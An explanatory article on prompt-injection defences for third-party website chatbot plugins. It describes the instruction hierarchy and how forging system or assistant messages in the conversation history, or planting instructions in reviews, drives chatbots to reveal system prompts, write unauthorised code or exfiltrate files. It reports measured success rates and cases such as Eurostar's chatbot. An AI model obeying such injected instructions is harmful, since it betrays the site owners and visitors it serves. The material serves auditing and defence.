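# Prompt-injection defences in third-party chatbot plugins for websites

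## How website chatbot plugins work and where prompt injection enters

A chatbot plugin is third-party software that puts an AI chatbot on a website and passes messages between the visitor and a model provider, the company that runs the language model (usually OpenAI, Anthropic or Google). Small businesses like them because they require little or no programming. The owner installs the plugin, writes a few lines about the business and links it to the product pages, and a chat window appears on the site, run by code the owner has probably never read.

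Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator, here the website owner, did not authorise. It works because the model receives both instructions and ordinary material as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Providers train their models to resist it, but that training depends on the plugin correctly labelling who wrote each piece of text. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 chatbot plugins and found that many get the labels wrong. Their study, which is the main evidence on the subject, identifies the plugins only as P1 to P17.

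### One question, from the browser to the model and back

A visitor to an imaginary online camping-stove shop has asked which stove suits winter trips, and the chatbot has recommended one. The visitor then asks whether it stays lit in wind. A script in the web page sends this question from the visitor's browser to a server. The server adds whatever else the model needs and sends everything to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. The model generates a reply, which travels back the same way to the chat window.

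The bundle is a list of messages. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) that labels its source for the model. In the stove shop example, the list might contain the following when the second question is asked.

| No. | Role | Who wrote the text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | the shop owner | Standing instructions: act as the shop's sales assistant, use only the shop's information, decline unrelated tasks |
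| 2 | assistant | the shop owner | A fixed greeting |
| 3 | user | the visitor | The question about winter trips |
| 4 | assistant | the model | A recommendation of one stove |
| 5 | user | the visitor | The question about wind |
| 6 | tool | the shop owner and a past customer | Two passages from the stove's product page: its specifications and a review |

Message 1 is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The greeting has the assistant role, although the model did not write it; most plugins let the owner set this starter message. The last message contains text from someone other than the owner or the visitor.

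A message's role affects how much authority its instructions have. According to OpenAI's API reference *Create a conversation*, instructions in the system role, or in a developer role of the same standing, take precedence over those in the user role. Models are trained to follow this ranking, which is known as the instruction hierarchy. Messages in the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model", but developers can write them too. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier turns need not come from its model Claude and that synthetic assistant messages are allowed. This has good uses, such as adding the shop's greeting. But whoever sends the list chooses the role for each message, and nothing in the list itself proves that the label is true.

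When Kaya and colleagues ran their experiments, Anthropic's and Google's models accepted a single system message at the start of a conversation, while OpenAI's accepted them anywhere. Newer Claude models also accept system messages partway through, after a user turn, and Anthropic gives these the same authority as the original system prompt. An auditor who reads the 2025 results should not assume that a Claude-based chatbot will still reject a second system message.

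Messages 1 to 4 must be sent again because the model keeps no memory from one request to the next. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Without the earlier recommendation, the "it" in the visitor's second question would refer to nothing. Somebody therefore has to store the conversation and resend it each turn.

Three of the 17 plugins hold a connection open between browser and server for the length of the chat (the WebSocket protocol), and the conversation is tied to that connection. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which don't retain anything from earlier requests. Kaya and colleagues found three ways these plugins store the conversation. Some keep it on a server, which may belong to the website or the plugin company. Others use a storage feature of the model provider. Eight leave it in the visitor's browser, which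 sends part or all of the history back with every new question.

Provider storage is more widely available than it was. OpenAI offers conversation objects that persist under their own identifier, so a plugin can send the new message with a reference to the earlier ones. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but its threads expire five minutes after their last request. A shopper who leaves to compare prices can easily be away longer than that, so a plugin built on this feature would still need its own copy of the conversation.

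### Retrieval and tools

Retrieval supplied the product-page passages in message 6. It finds passages in a stored knowledge base that match the visitor's question and adds them to the model's input. Before any visitor arrives, the plugin's scraper reads the website, strips out most of the HTML structure and keeps the visible text. The plugin, or more often an outside service such as Pinecone, cuts the text into fragments and makes them searchable by meaning. Kaya and colleagues rebuilt this process for their experiments, using 35 product pages from a real water-bottle shop. They used fragments of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each overlapping the next by 300, to match the settings of OpenAI's file search. A fragment of that size can easily contain both a product description and the review printed below it.

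Many plugins repeat the scraping on a schedule to keep the chatbot up to date with the site. Some skip the search and copy a whole source, or the text of the page the visitor has open, into the model's input. One plugin, P14, uses scraped text only for fine-tuning, further training that changes the model itself.

A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search, an order lookup or a notification. The plugin sends the model a description of each tool and when to use it. If a visitor asks where an order is, the model can reply with a request to run the lookup with the order number. The plugin's code runs the function and adds the result to the message list, ideally in the tool role, and the model uses the result to write its answer. Owners can connect ready-made services for web search, calendars or Slack messages, and some plugins let them attach their own functions, including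 ones that execute code on the server.

Prompt injection can make a chatbot with tools take actions, as well as produce text that embarrasses its owner or run up a bill. When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. P1, the most widely used plugin in the study, introduced tools in February 2025. By April, the researchers had found 144 P1 chatbots with tools switched on, including 42 that used tools defined by the site's own developers.

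### Whose server calls the model

Chatbot plugins come in two designs. In one, the website's own server calls the model provider. The owner opens an account with the provider, pays for use and gives the plugin an API key, the secret string that identifies the account. Plugins for WordPress, the most common system for building websites, work this way. In the other, the visitor's browser talks to the plugin company's server, and that server calls the model. The owner pays the company a subscription fee and gets a dashboard. All ten general-purpose plugins in the Santa Barbara study, which run on any kind of website, use this design.

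What an auditor can see depends on who holds the account with the model provider. A website owner with an API key can usually open the provider's logs and read exactly what the model received, including the message roles. If the plugin company holds the account, the owner has to rely on its dashboard, which tends to show little more than visitors' questions and the chatbot's answers. For nearly all the general-purpose plugins, Kaya and colleagues could not look up the role given to retrieved text and had to infer it by questioning their own test chatbots.

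The choice of design also affects who can fix a fault. When a plugin company's server sits in the middle, the company can change the server's behaviour for every customer at once. One plugin, P12, used neither design. It called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's API key in plain text on more than 130 sites.

### Where injected text gets in

Direct injection is prompt injection sent by the person using the chatbot. At the stove shop, a visitor can type something into the question box that tries to override the owner's instructions. This text reaches the model as a user message, with the limited authority of that role. If the browser also supplies the earlier messages, the visitor can alter the recommendation in message 4 or add a system message the owner never wrote. This is called history forging, and it requires only a tampered web request.

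In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the chatbot reads, such as a customer review, and the user does nothing wrong. The reviewer in message 6 might never open the chat window. The scraper collects the review, retrieval later matches it to a question about that stove, and the chatbot receives the planted instructions along with the specifications. The instructions can stay in the knowledge base and affect later visitors until someone removes them. Attackers can also plant instructions in the results of a web search tool, since anyone can publish a web page.

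Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model provider's safeguards, though people often confuse the two. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the parties involved. Jailbreaking involves a trusted provider and an untrusted user. Prompt injection adds a third party, the application's developer, whose intentions the attacker subverts, and the untrusted party may be an outside source of data instead of the user. The difference matters to website owners because the provider's safeguards aren't meant to block requests that the provider allows. If someone gets the stove shop's chatbot to write Python code, the request breaks none of the provider's rules, but the shop still pays for the answer.

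*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with two older web attacks. In SQL injection, text typed into a form runs as a database command, and in cross-site scripting, it runs as code in another visitor's browser. OWASP, a community project on web security, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of language-model risks, and the standard catalogue of software weaknesses gives it its own entry, CWE-1427.

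The amount of injected text already on the web is harder to estimate. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known attacks on AI systems that browse the web, and found an overwhelming number of false positives, many in research papers. Most of the real cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The scan covered attacks on visiting AI agents, so it doesn't show how many attacks target a shop's own chatbot.

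### ChatGPT plugins, which are something else

"Plugin" can also mean an outside service added to a chatbot, rather than a chatbot added to a website. OpenAI began to let people add such plugins, for tasks such as flight search, to ChatGPT in March 2023. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, analysed 268 of them and found numerous examples with the potential to attack users or the platform. The best-known demonstration dates from May 2023, when Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* drew attention to work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a browsing plugin, instructions on the page led it to fetch the user's latest email through a second plugin, from the automation company Zapier, and send a summary to an address the attacker controlled. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's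 *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that Zapier then added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. OpenAI allowed no new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its community forum. Plugins were replaced by "actions" inside custom versions of ChatGPT and later by apps, which outside developers could submit from December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory on 9 July 2026 (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), where a plugin is a package of instructions and connected apps for a particular task (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

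### How many websites use chatbot plugins

To choose their sample, Kaya and colleagues searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They kept the seven that had at least 50 installations, used a language model for more than writing content, ran reliably on their test site, and could be customised with the site's data. They found the ten general-purpose plugins through search engines and comparison articles, and left out three more, used by about 300 sites in total, that had no free tier or short subscription for testing.

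Each plugin leaves a marker in a page's HTML, so the researchers searched Common Crawl for these markers. The August 2024 archive contained 10,417 websites with a marker, 3,534 of them with WordPress plugins and 6,883 with general-purpose ones. By April 2025 the total was 17,474, a rise of 68%. That total includes nearly 1,200 sites using two plugins that have no figure for August 2024; without them the rise is 56%. P1 and P2 together account for more than 60% of the April total. The sites include online shops, universities, local governments and international airports.

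A marker does not guarantee a working chatbot. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 of the sites at random and found a visible chatbot on 162 and a working one on 125. Most of the broken ones belonged to owners who ran their own provider account, and the most common cause was an exhausted OpenAI quota. Based on the reported numbers, about 46% of the WordPress sites in the sample had a chatbot that answered, compared with 74% of the others. Applying those rates to the August 2024 list gives roughly 6,700 live chatbots, which is a better measure than the headline figure of what an attacker could reach.

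In other respects the count is too low. It covers only 17 plugins and misses website builders such as Wix, where the chatbot leaves no clear trace in the page. Kaya and colleagues also deliberately left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom. They describe these as more expensive, more complex and generally less prone to the faults they were studying, but they did not test them for those faults. There seems to be no newer count. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), a paper on chatbots that manipulate customers, still relied on the Santa Barbara figure of more than 10,000 websites.

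## What the model's own protections need from the plugin

The instruction hierarchy is the main protection against prompt injection that providers build into the model. It ranks tool outputs below both system and user messages, so the model should follow the shop owner's rules over an instruction hidden in a customer review. Whether the model does so depends partly on the plugin.

### How a role reaches the model

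A language model reads one continuous sequence of tokens rather than a list of messages. The system prompt, the visitor's questions, the model's earlier replies and any retrieved passages follow one another in that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how roles entered it. Early models continued whatever text they received, and might follow a question with another question. People learned to write out the parts of a dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" where the model should take over. Role tags later replaced these typed cues. They are special tokens that software inserts around each message and that users do not control.

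At the stove shop, the plugin sends six messages, each labelled with a role. The provider's software turns each label into tags around the message, starting with the system message that holds the owner's instructions and ending with the review. The visitor can't write these tags, but the plugin decides where they go. If it labels the review "system", the provider puts real system tags around it, and the model has no separate record of where the text came from.

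The tags have no authority until the model is trained to give them some. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed a method for this. According to the summary in *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), Wallace and colleagues generated artificial prompts containing conflicting instructions and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the more privileged one. For example, the system message might limit the model to questions about stoves, while the user message tells it to ignore that limit, and the model is trained to keep to the limit. This training made the model follow the ranking of instructions more often and resist prompt injection better. Other developers have since trained the same ranking with reinforcement learning. All of these methods produce a learned tendency, with no separate program to compare the ranks and block the lower-ranked instruction.

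### The rule as providers state it now

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should put the higher level first when two conflict. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as better judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

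The Spec treats the shop owner as a developer, so the shop's system prompt outranks visitors' messages but not OpenAI's rules. The vocabulary is confusing because the Spec also uses "system" for a level of rules that developers cannot override.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties, which covers the planted review better than the old categories of misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. However, the Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

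Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference matters little to a plugin developer, because whether a model applies a ranking or uses judgment, it can weigh the owner's wishes against a stranger's only if it can tell which text came from each.

### Four assumptions about the message list

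The training relies on the plugin to make four things true.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the operator writes in the system role | Someone else's text gains the owner's authority |
| Assistant messages contain what the model really said, or what the operator chose to put there | A visitor can show the model a record of having agreed to something |
| Visitors write only in the user role | A visitor can speak as the owner or as the model |
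| Outside text arrives as tool output | A review competes with the owner's instructions, or with the visitor's question |

A plugin can undermine the model's protections through a small mistake. For example, if it copies a visitor's name from a contact form into the system prompt, the visitor can insert a short piece of text that appears to come from the owner. Product descriptions are harder to handle because the owner wrote them as reference material, and the same fragment of text can also contain a review. Kaya and colleagues found that only one of the 15 plugins that add scraped text to the model's input puts it in the tool role.

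Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give a formal version of the hierarchy that makes the cost of a false label easy to see. Every message has a level, in the order system > user > history > tool, where history means earlier turns of the conversation. Let I be the set of all instructions in the messages, and let ℓ(i) be the level of the message that contains instruction i. The instructions that the model should follow, called the active set A, are then

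A = I − { i : some j in I conflicts with i, and ℓ(j) > ℓ(i) }

An instruction no longer applies if it conflicts with one at a strictly higher level. Conflict includes going beyond what the higher-ranking parties authorised, as well as breaking an explicit prohibition.

The review may contain an instruction that the owner's system prompt forbids. If the plugin puts the review in the tool role, the owner's instruction has the higher level and the model should ignore the review's. If the plugin puts the review in the system role, both instructions apply at the same level, and the rule gives the model no way to choose between them. The review also then outranks the visitor. If its instruction conflicts with the visitor's question, a model that applies the hierarchy perfectly should set the question aside and follow the review, so better training in the hierarchy would make this failure more consistent.

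Giving text the wrong role does less harm when that role has lower priority. If a plugin puts a review in the user role, the site owner's instructions still take priority over it, but the review has the same priority as the visitor's messages. This difference also helps an auditor decide which faults to fix first.

A forged assistant message can influence the model without giving orders, even though this ranking places history below the user's current message. Ye and colleagues explain that the assistant tag marks text as the model's own output, to trust and continue from. A forged message can therefore make the model appear to have already agreed to an unusual request, and the easiest continuation is to comply. Kaya and colleagues accordingly treat both assistant and system as privileged roles that visitors should never be able to write in.

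Even with correct labels, the model must work out whether a piece of text is an instruction, which can depend on what the user has asked for. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company's next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the email is only data. If the user has asked the model to answer new emails, the email becomes a request to reveal the release date, which the system prompt forbids. The email has the tool role in both cases. A shop chatbot that only answers questions about products rarely meets this problem, but one that can act on incoming messages meets it constantly.

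### The same list on different models

During the Santa Barbara study, the providers' different rules on where system messages may appear protected some websites by accident. A plugin that passed a forged system message to Anthropic or Google usually got an error, even though the plugin itself had checked nothing. Models from all three providers still accepted forged assistant messages. Website owners can't rely on the system-message error with the newer Claude models, which no longer limit a conversation to a single system message at the start.

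Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also vary. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran 14 of them. The chat template for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models rejects a system message that isn't first, although the template for the older Qwen 3 accepts one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models take the operator's text in a developer message. All three formats put tool definitions in the same privileged part of the input as the operator's text, ahead of the conversation, so whoever writes a tool's description is in effect adding text alongside the operator's.

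Many plugins let the owner choose a model from a menu. After a switch, the new model can accept a forged message that caused an error with the old one, even though the plugin's code hasn't changed. An auditor should therefore test the plugin's own handling of roles, and repeat the test for each model on the menu.

### How much the label counts

Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on the style of the text rather than its tags, so the assumption made so far, that models go by the tags, does not always hold. To measure this, they took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags (the usual four and one for the model's private reasoning), and trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations.

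They then applied it to 200 real conversations on four open-weight models, moving the users' messages into tool tags. The classifier still gave the user role an average of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user in almost the same way as text with a user tag.

Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In a further test, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a planted command to send away a private file. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, which in some versions claimed to come from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier gave the command the lowest user scores, and 70% where it gave the highest. Text imitating a model's private reasoning also raised compliance with harmful requests,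 from near zero to about 60% across six OpenAI models. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut compliance from 61% to 10%.

System messages have another weakness. The classifier's score for the system role fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the input, and inserting system tags later in the input did not restore it. Ye and colleagues say this is why long system prompts become less effective. They also cite earlier studies in which swapping instructions between roles often did not change the output.

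Zeng's experiments on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, are consistent with these results. Zeng gave it pairs of contradictory instructions, such as two different length limits, and estimated how much each contributed to the first token of the reply. When one instruction was in the system message and the other in the user message, the system instruction contributed at least as much as the other in only 6.5% of prompts. When both were in the user message and one was described in the prompt as backed by most professionals, that instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of prompts.

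The Santa Barbara results seem to point the other way. Kaya and colleagues got chatbots to perform unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of attempts when role boundaries were broken, compared with 0–25% when they held. Some of the disagreement comes from the models, since they tested 11 commercial ones, while the measurements of internal activations required open weights. Their comparison also changed more than the role. Attackers using the system or assistant role could put the planted instructions in a separate message before an ordinary question, but those limited to the user role had to put both in one message. The gap therefore measures everything an attacker gains from a plugin that accepts forged messages. Website owners need that total, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the role tag.

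The wording of the attacks may matter as well. Kaya and colleagues deliberately used a common style of override prompt rather than inventing new ones. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist such prompts largely because they have memorised the pattern, and cite work in which human attackers approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If Ye and colleagues are right, the low success rates in the user role partly reflect how familiar the attacks were, and a persistent attacker could do better even if every label were correct.

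### What correct labels buy

Laddha and colleagues provide the cleanest test of the label itself, because they kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only its delivery. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains up to five conflicting instructions. In one, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalisation style for the names in a piece of data. The model Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which the hierarchy ranks last. The study used code, rather than another model, to determine which instruction each of the 1.88 million replies followed.

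The results depended heavily on the family of models. The operator's instruction, sent first in the system or developer message, won 6 to 17% of its conflicts with a later instruction on Qwen 3 and 12 to 42% on Qwen 3.5. On the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, it won 63% and 76%. (These shares leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When they are counted, the smaller gpt-oss model drops to 35% and the larger to 51%.)

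One comparison on gpt-oss isolates the effect of the role quite well. When the operator's instruction came last, the model followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was put in a real developer message, but in only 54 to 63% if the same words were put in a user message with a line of plain text naming the operator as their source. The role therefore affects a model trained to respect it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that late system tags leave no internal trace, especially as Ye and colleagues also studied both gpt-oss models. A model may well respond to a tag in ways that their classifier does not detect.

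The order of conflicting instructions affected which one the model followed in every case. When both were in one message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23 to 63% of the time, and most favoured the later message. A plugin that pastes a review into the same message as the visitor's question therefore changes which instruction the model is likely to follow, even if the plugin assigns the right role. Message order is worth testing as thoroughly as roles.

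When the model had to call a tool or write a file, an operator instruction sent first prevailed less often in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues can't fully explain it, because the system message also placed the instruction next to the tool definitions. The gap did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no tools. These results are a reason to check whether the owner's rules still hold once tools are switched on. Moving the rules into the user role would be a mistake, because they would then rank no higher than a visitor's text.

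Moving the policy to the end raised the operator's wins by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. But the operator won a majority in only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations, and injected text that arrives late also benefits from being near the end.

The study tested plain disagreements between short instructions, with no attacker and no commercial models, so it can't supply a failure rate for a chatbot running on GPT or Claude. It does show that a correct label doesn't guarantee that the owner's instruction will win. On a model that the provider has trained to use these labels, a correct label makes the owner's instruction win more often, while a false one removes that advantage or gives it to the attacker. Owners also can't rely on a warning when an instruction loses, since a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side mentioned the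 conflict or hedged.

### Long conversations and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can see where the hierarchy fails. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which of them prevails, and writing a reply that follows the decision. They took test conversations with a known conflict between the system prompt and the final user message, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. An evaluator model then assigned each failure to the stage where it began.

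Longer conversations generally produced more failures, and the type of failure changed. In tasks about following rules, such as limits on word count, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly by making the wrong decision when the conflicting messages were close together. With more turns in between, it increasingly failed to find the system instruction at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks rose slightly with length, and in most of them the model reached the right decision in its reasoning but didn't follow it in its reply. In one of these tests, the system prompt contained a secret access code and the user asked for the instructions in another form. The model reasoned that the code had to stay out of the reply, then included it anyway.

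The steepest decline came in a small experiment with Gemma-4-31B. The system prompt required answers in English, but the last message asked for French. The model answered in English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model only to detect the conflict, however, it did so almost perfectly at every conversation length.

They used this gap to build two monitors. One checks the incoming messages for conflicts while the model prepares its reply, and the other reviews the draft and sends it back for correction. On rule-following tasks, the stronger monitor cut failures by 81 to 99% across three models. On GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. Most quick checks of a chatbot consist of a single question, and these results suggest that auditors should repeat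 them after eight or ten turns of ordinary shopping talk.

### More sources than roles

The text in a website chatbot's prompt may come from more kinds of author than the message format has roles. The plugin company supplies default instructions, the site owner adds rules, a manufacturer writes the specifications, customers write reviews and the visitor asks questions. Giving each a numbered rank and having the model use the ranks to resolve conflicts would be convenient.

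Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with up to 12 ranks in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They tagged each instruction with its rank and told the model that lower numbers took priority. Even the best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, and accuracy fell as the number of ranks grew. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than 8% when only the way the tags expressed the ranks changed. The scoring was strict, though, because violating one instruction failed the whole task. After resolving conflicts by rank, a model had an average of six style rules to follow in each coding task. If it followed each rule 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all six only about 40% of the time.

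Using fewer ranks helps, but not enough to make them a security boundary. Laddha and colleagues found no model that kept even two declared ranks in order in 95% of usable replies. Both studies also used only genuine tags. On a real website, an attacker could try to write a high-rank tag into a review, and the plugin would have to remove it before passing the review to the model. A plugin that can identify a review to rank it can also leave it out, which does not depend on the model following any instruction.

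## Keeping the conversation history out of the visitor's control

The instruction hierarchy assumes that visitors never write in the system or assistant role. Eight of the 17 plugins in the Santa Barbara study let visitors do so by keeping the conversation in the browser and passing the browser's copy to the model without checking it.

This makes history forging possible. At the stove shop, a visitor could replace the earlier recommendation with a reply in which the chatbot agrees to write software, or insert a system message that gives the chatbot a different job. The plugin's server then adds the real system prompt and sends everything to the provider. The model still receives the owner's instructions, but a forged system message has the same rank as they do and comes later in the conversation.

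Kaya and colleagues found that seven of the eight plugins accepted forged messages in both roles, and the eighth, P7, accepted them only in the assistant role. In August 2024 the eight plugins were on about 8,000 websites, and about 6,400 of those sites used P1 or P2. P1 has since moved the history to its own server. The other seven plugins were on roughly 5,700 sites in April 2025.

Owners had little chance of noticing a forgery because the plugins' dashboards left out forged system messages and kept showing the original greeting even when an attacker had deleted or replaced it. But owners who use P2, P7 or P12 can find the forged messages in the model provider's logs.

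An auditor can check for the fault with a harmless edit. After the chatbot recommends a stove, the auditor changes the stove's name in the browser's copy of that reply and asks the chatbot which stove it recommended. If the answer gives the new name, the plugin accepts altered history.

### The test on 300 live websites

Kaya and colleagues tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used P1. As a control, they sent the normal greeting followed by a plain request for the prompt, which worked on 1% of the chatbots. They then forged an earlier message telling the model to reveal its instructions when asked. This worked on 56% of the chatbots when the forged message had the system role and on 55% when it had the assistant role.

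In total, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed their prompts. The two roles had almost equal success rates, but the total implies that nearly half of the 219 revealed them for only one role. Some of this is chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. An audit that tries one role once would miss many vulnerable chatbots.

The rise from 1% to 56% overstates the effect of forging, because the control was a plain question while the forged messages contained an attack. The comparison therefore changes the wording as well as the role. A fairer control would be the same attack typed by a visitor as an ordinary question, which the researchers tested in the laboratory.

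They also had no copies of the real prompts to compare with the answers. They counted a leak when at least three sentences read like instructions to a chatbot, which a model could invent. However, 76% of the extracted prompts contained more than four fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. Models are unlikely to have guessed those, so most of the leaks were probably real.

### The same attacks in the laboratory

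For the laboratory tests, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for the water-bottle shop and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested it with each of three system prompts based on ones they had found on live websites. In the "insecure" prompt, they told the model to act as a sales agent but set no strict limits. The other two used prompt hardening, which means adding explicit limits and refusal rules to a system prompt or a tool's instructions. In one, they told the model not to perform tasks unrelated to its role, and in the other they also banned programming by name.

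The researchers tried two attacks that directly concern the history. They counted prompt extraction as successful if the answer contained passages from the real system prompt, and task hijacking as successful if the sales chatbot wrote a short Python program. They ran each combination of model, system prompt and role ten times.

Only OpenAI's five models accepted a system message in the middle of a conversation, so the paper's average for the system role covers five models, while its averages for the other roles cover 11. A fair comparison of the roles can therefore include only the OpenAI models. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

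| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Typed as the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Insecure | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Prompt extraction | Hardened | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Prompt extraction | Hardened, programming banned | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Task hijacking | Insecure | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Task hijacking | Hardened | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Task hijacking | Hardened, programming banned | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

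Hardening the prompt helped much more against task hijacking than against prompt extraction. A prompt that explicitly banned programming cut successful hijacking through forged system messages from 9.8 to 2.4 in ten, but it did nothing to stop those messages from extracting the prompt itself. The lower rate applies only to programming, the one task the prompt named, and an owner can't list every unwanted task in advance.

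Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4.1 revealed its prompt in all 60 runs with a forged message, regardless of the system prompt. The reasoning model o4-mini never revealed its prompt, but with the insecure prompt it failed the other test completely, writing the program in all ten runs with a forged system message.

Forged messages were not always more effective. With the insecure prompt, Google's three Gemini models revealed their instructions in 25 of 30 runs when the attack was in the user's message and in 18 of 30 when it was in a forged assistant message. The hardened prompt stopped the attack in all 30 runs when it was in the user's message, but in only one of 30 when it was in a forged assistant message.

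The same pattern holds across all 11 models. With the two hardened prompts, typed attacks succeeded in one of 440 runs, while forged assistant messages succeeded in 147 of 440 (33%). A careful system prompt loses most of its protection if the plugin accepts a forged history.

Kaya and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the hierarchy's training. The training covers users who try to override the system message, but not forged histories that change the role label, which can be a single token. They also tested two other styles of attack on a smaller scale, and exploiting the plugins' faults again raised success rates, by up to about three times.

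These figures don't measure how often a chatbot running today would fail. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the typed attacks had to fit into one message, while the forged ones could use two.

### Eurostar's chatbot

Large companies make the same mistake. The chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, sent the whole conversation to its server on every turn. A filter checked for disallowed content, and messages that passed could carry a cryptographic signature to prove it. Willing (2025) reports in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found that the server checked only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore put anything in the earlier messages as long as the latest one passed the filter.

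Using this method, Donald obtained the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. Donald also got the chatbot to return arbitrary HTML, which the chat window displayed without cleaning. The server also accepted ordinary words as conversation and message identifiers. The tests exposed no other customer's data. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said the chatbot was not connected to customer accounts or internal systems.

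The two sides also quarrelled over how Eurostar handled the report. Donald submitted it in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. After a colleague raised the matter on LinkedIn, Eurostar suggested at one point that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

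A developer of software for testing language models objected that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. The developer argued that a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm, for example by reading another customer's messages or changing a booking, and that Donald had shown neither a crossed boundary nor harm. Anyone can steer a public help chatbot by typing different text, and an attacker gains little by getting past its filter if the chatbot has no private data or special powers. A system prompt is not necessarily secret either, since Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps. The developer accepted that the unsafe HTML was a real bug, though a minor one as demonstrated, and agreed with the recommended fixes.

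The objection is fair as a judgment of how serious the Eurostar findings were. It matters less for a small shop, where a forged history usually harms the owner and need not involve other customers' data. About 97% of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted told the chatbot to decline questions outside its purpose. A visitor who forges a history to get free programming help overrides that instruction, and the owner pays for the usage. After the researchers reported the fault, P1 rewrote its standard prompts to forbid programming. The researchers think P1 was probably responding to real abuse that users had reported.

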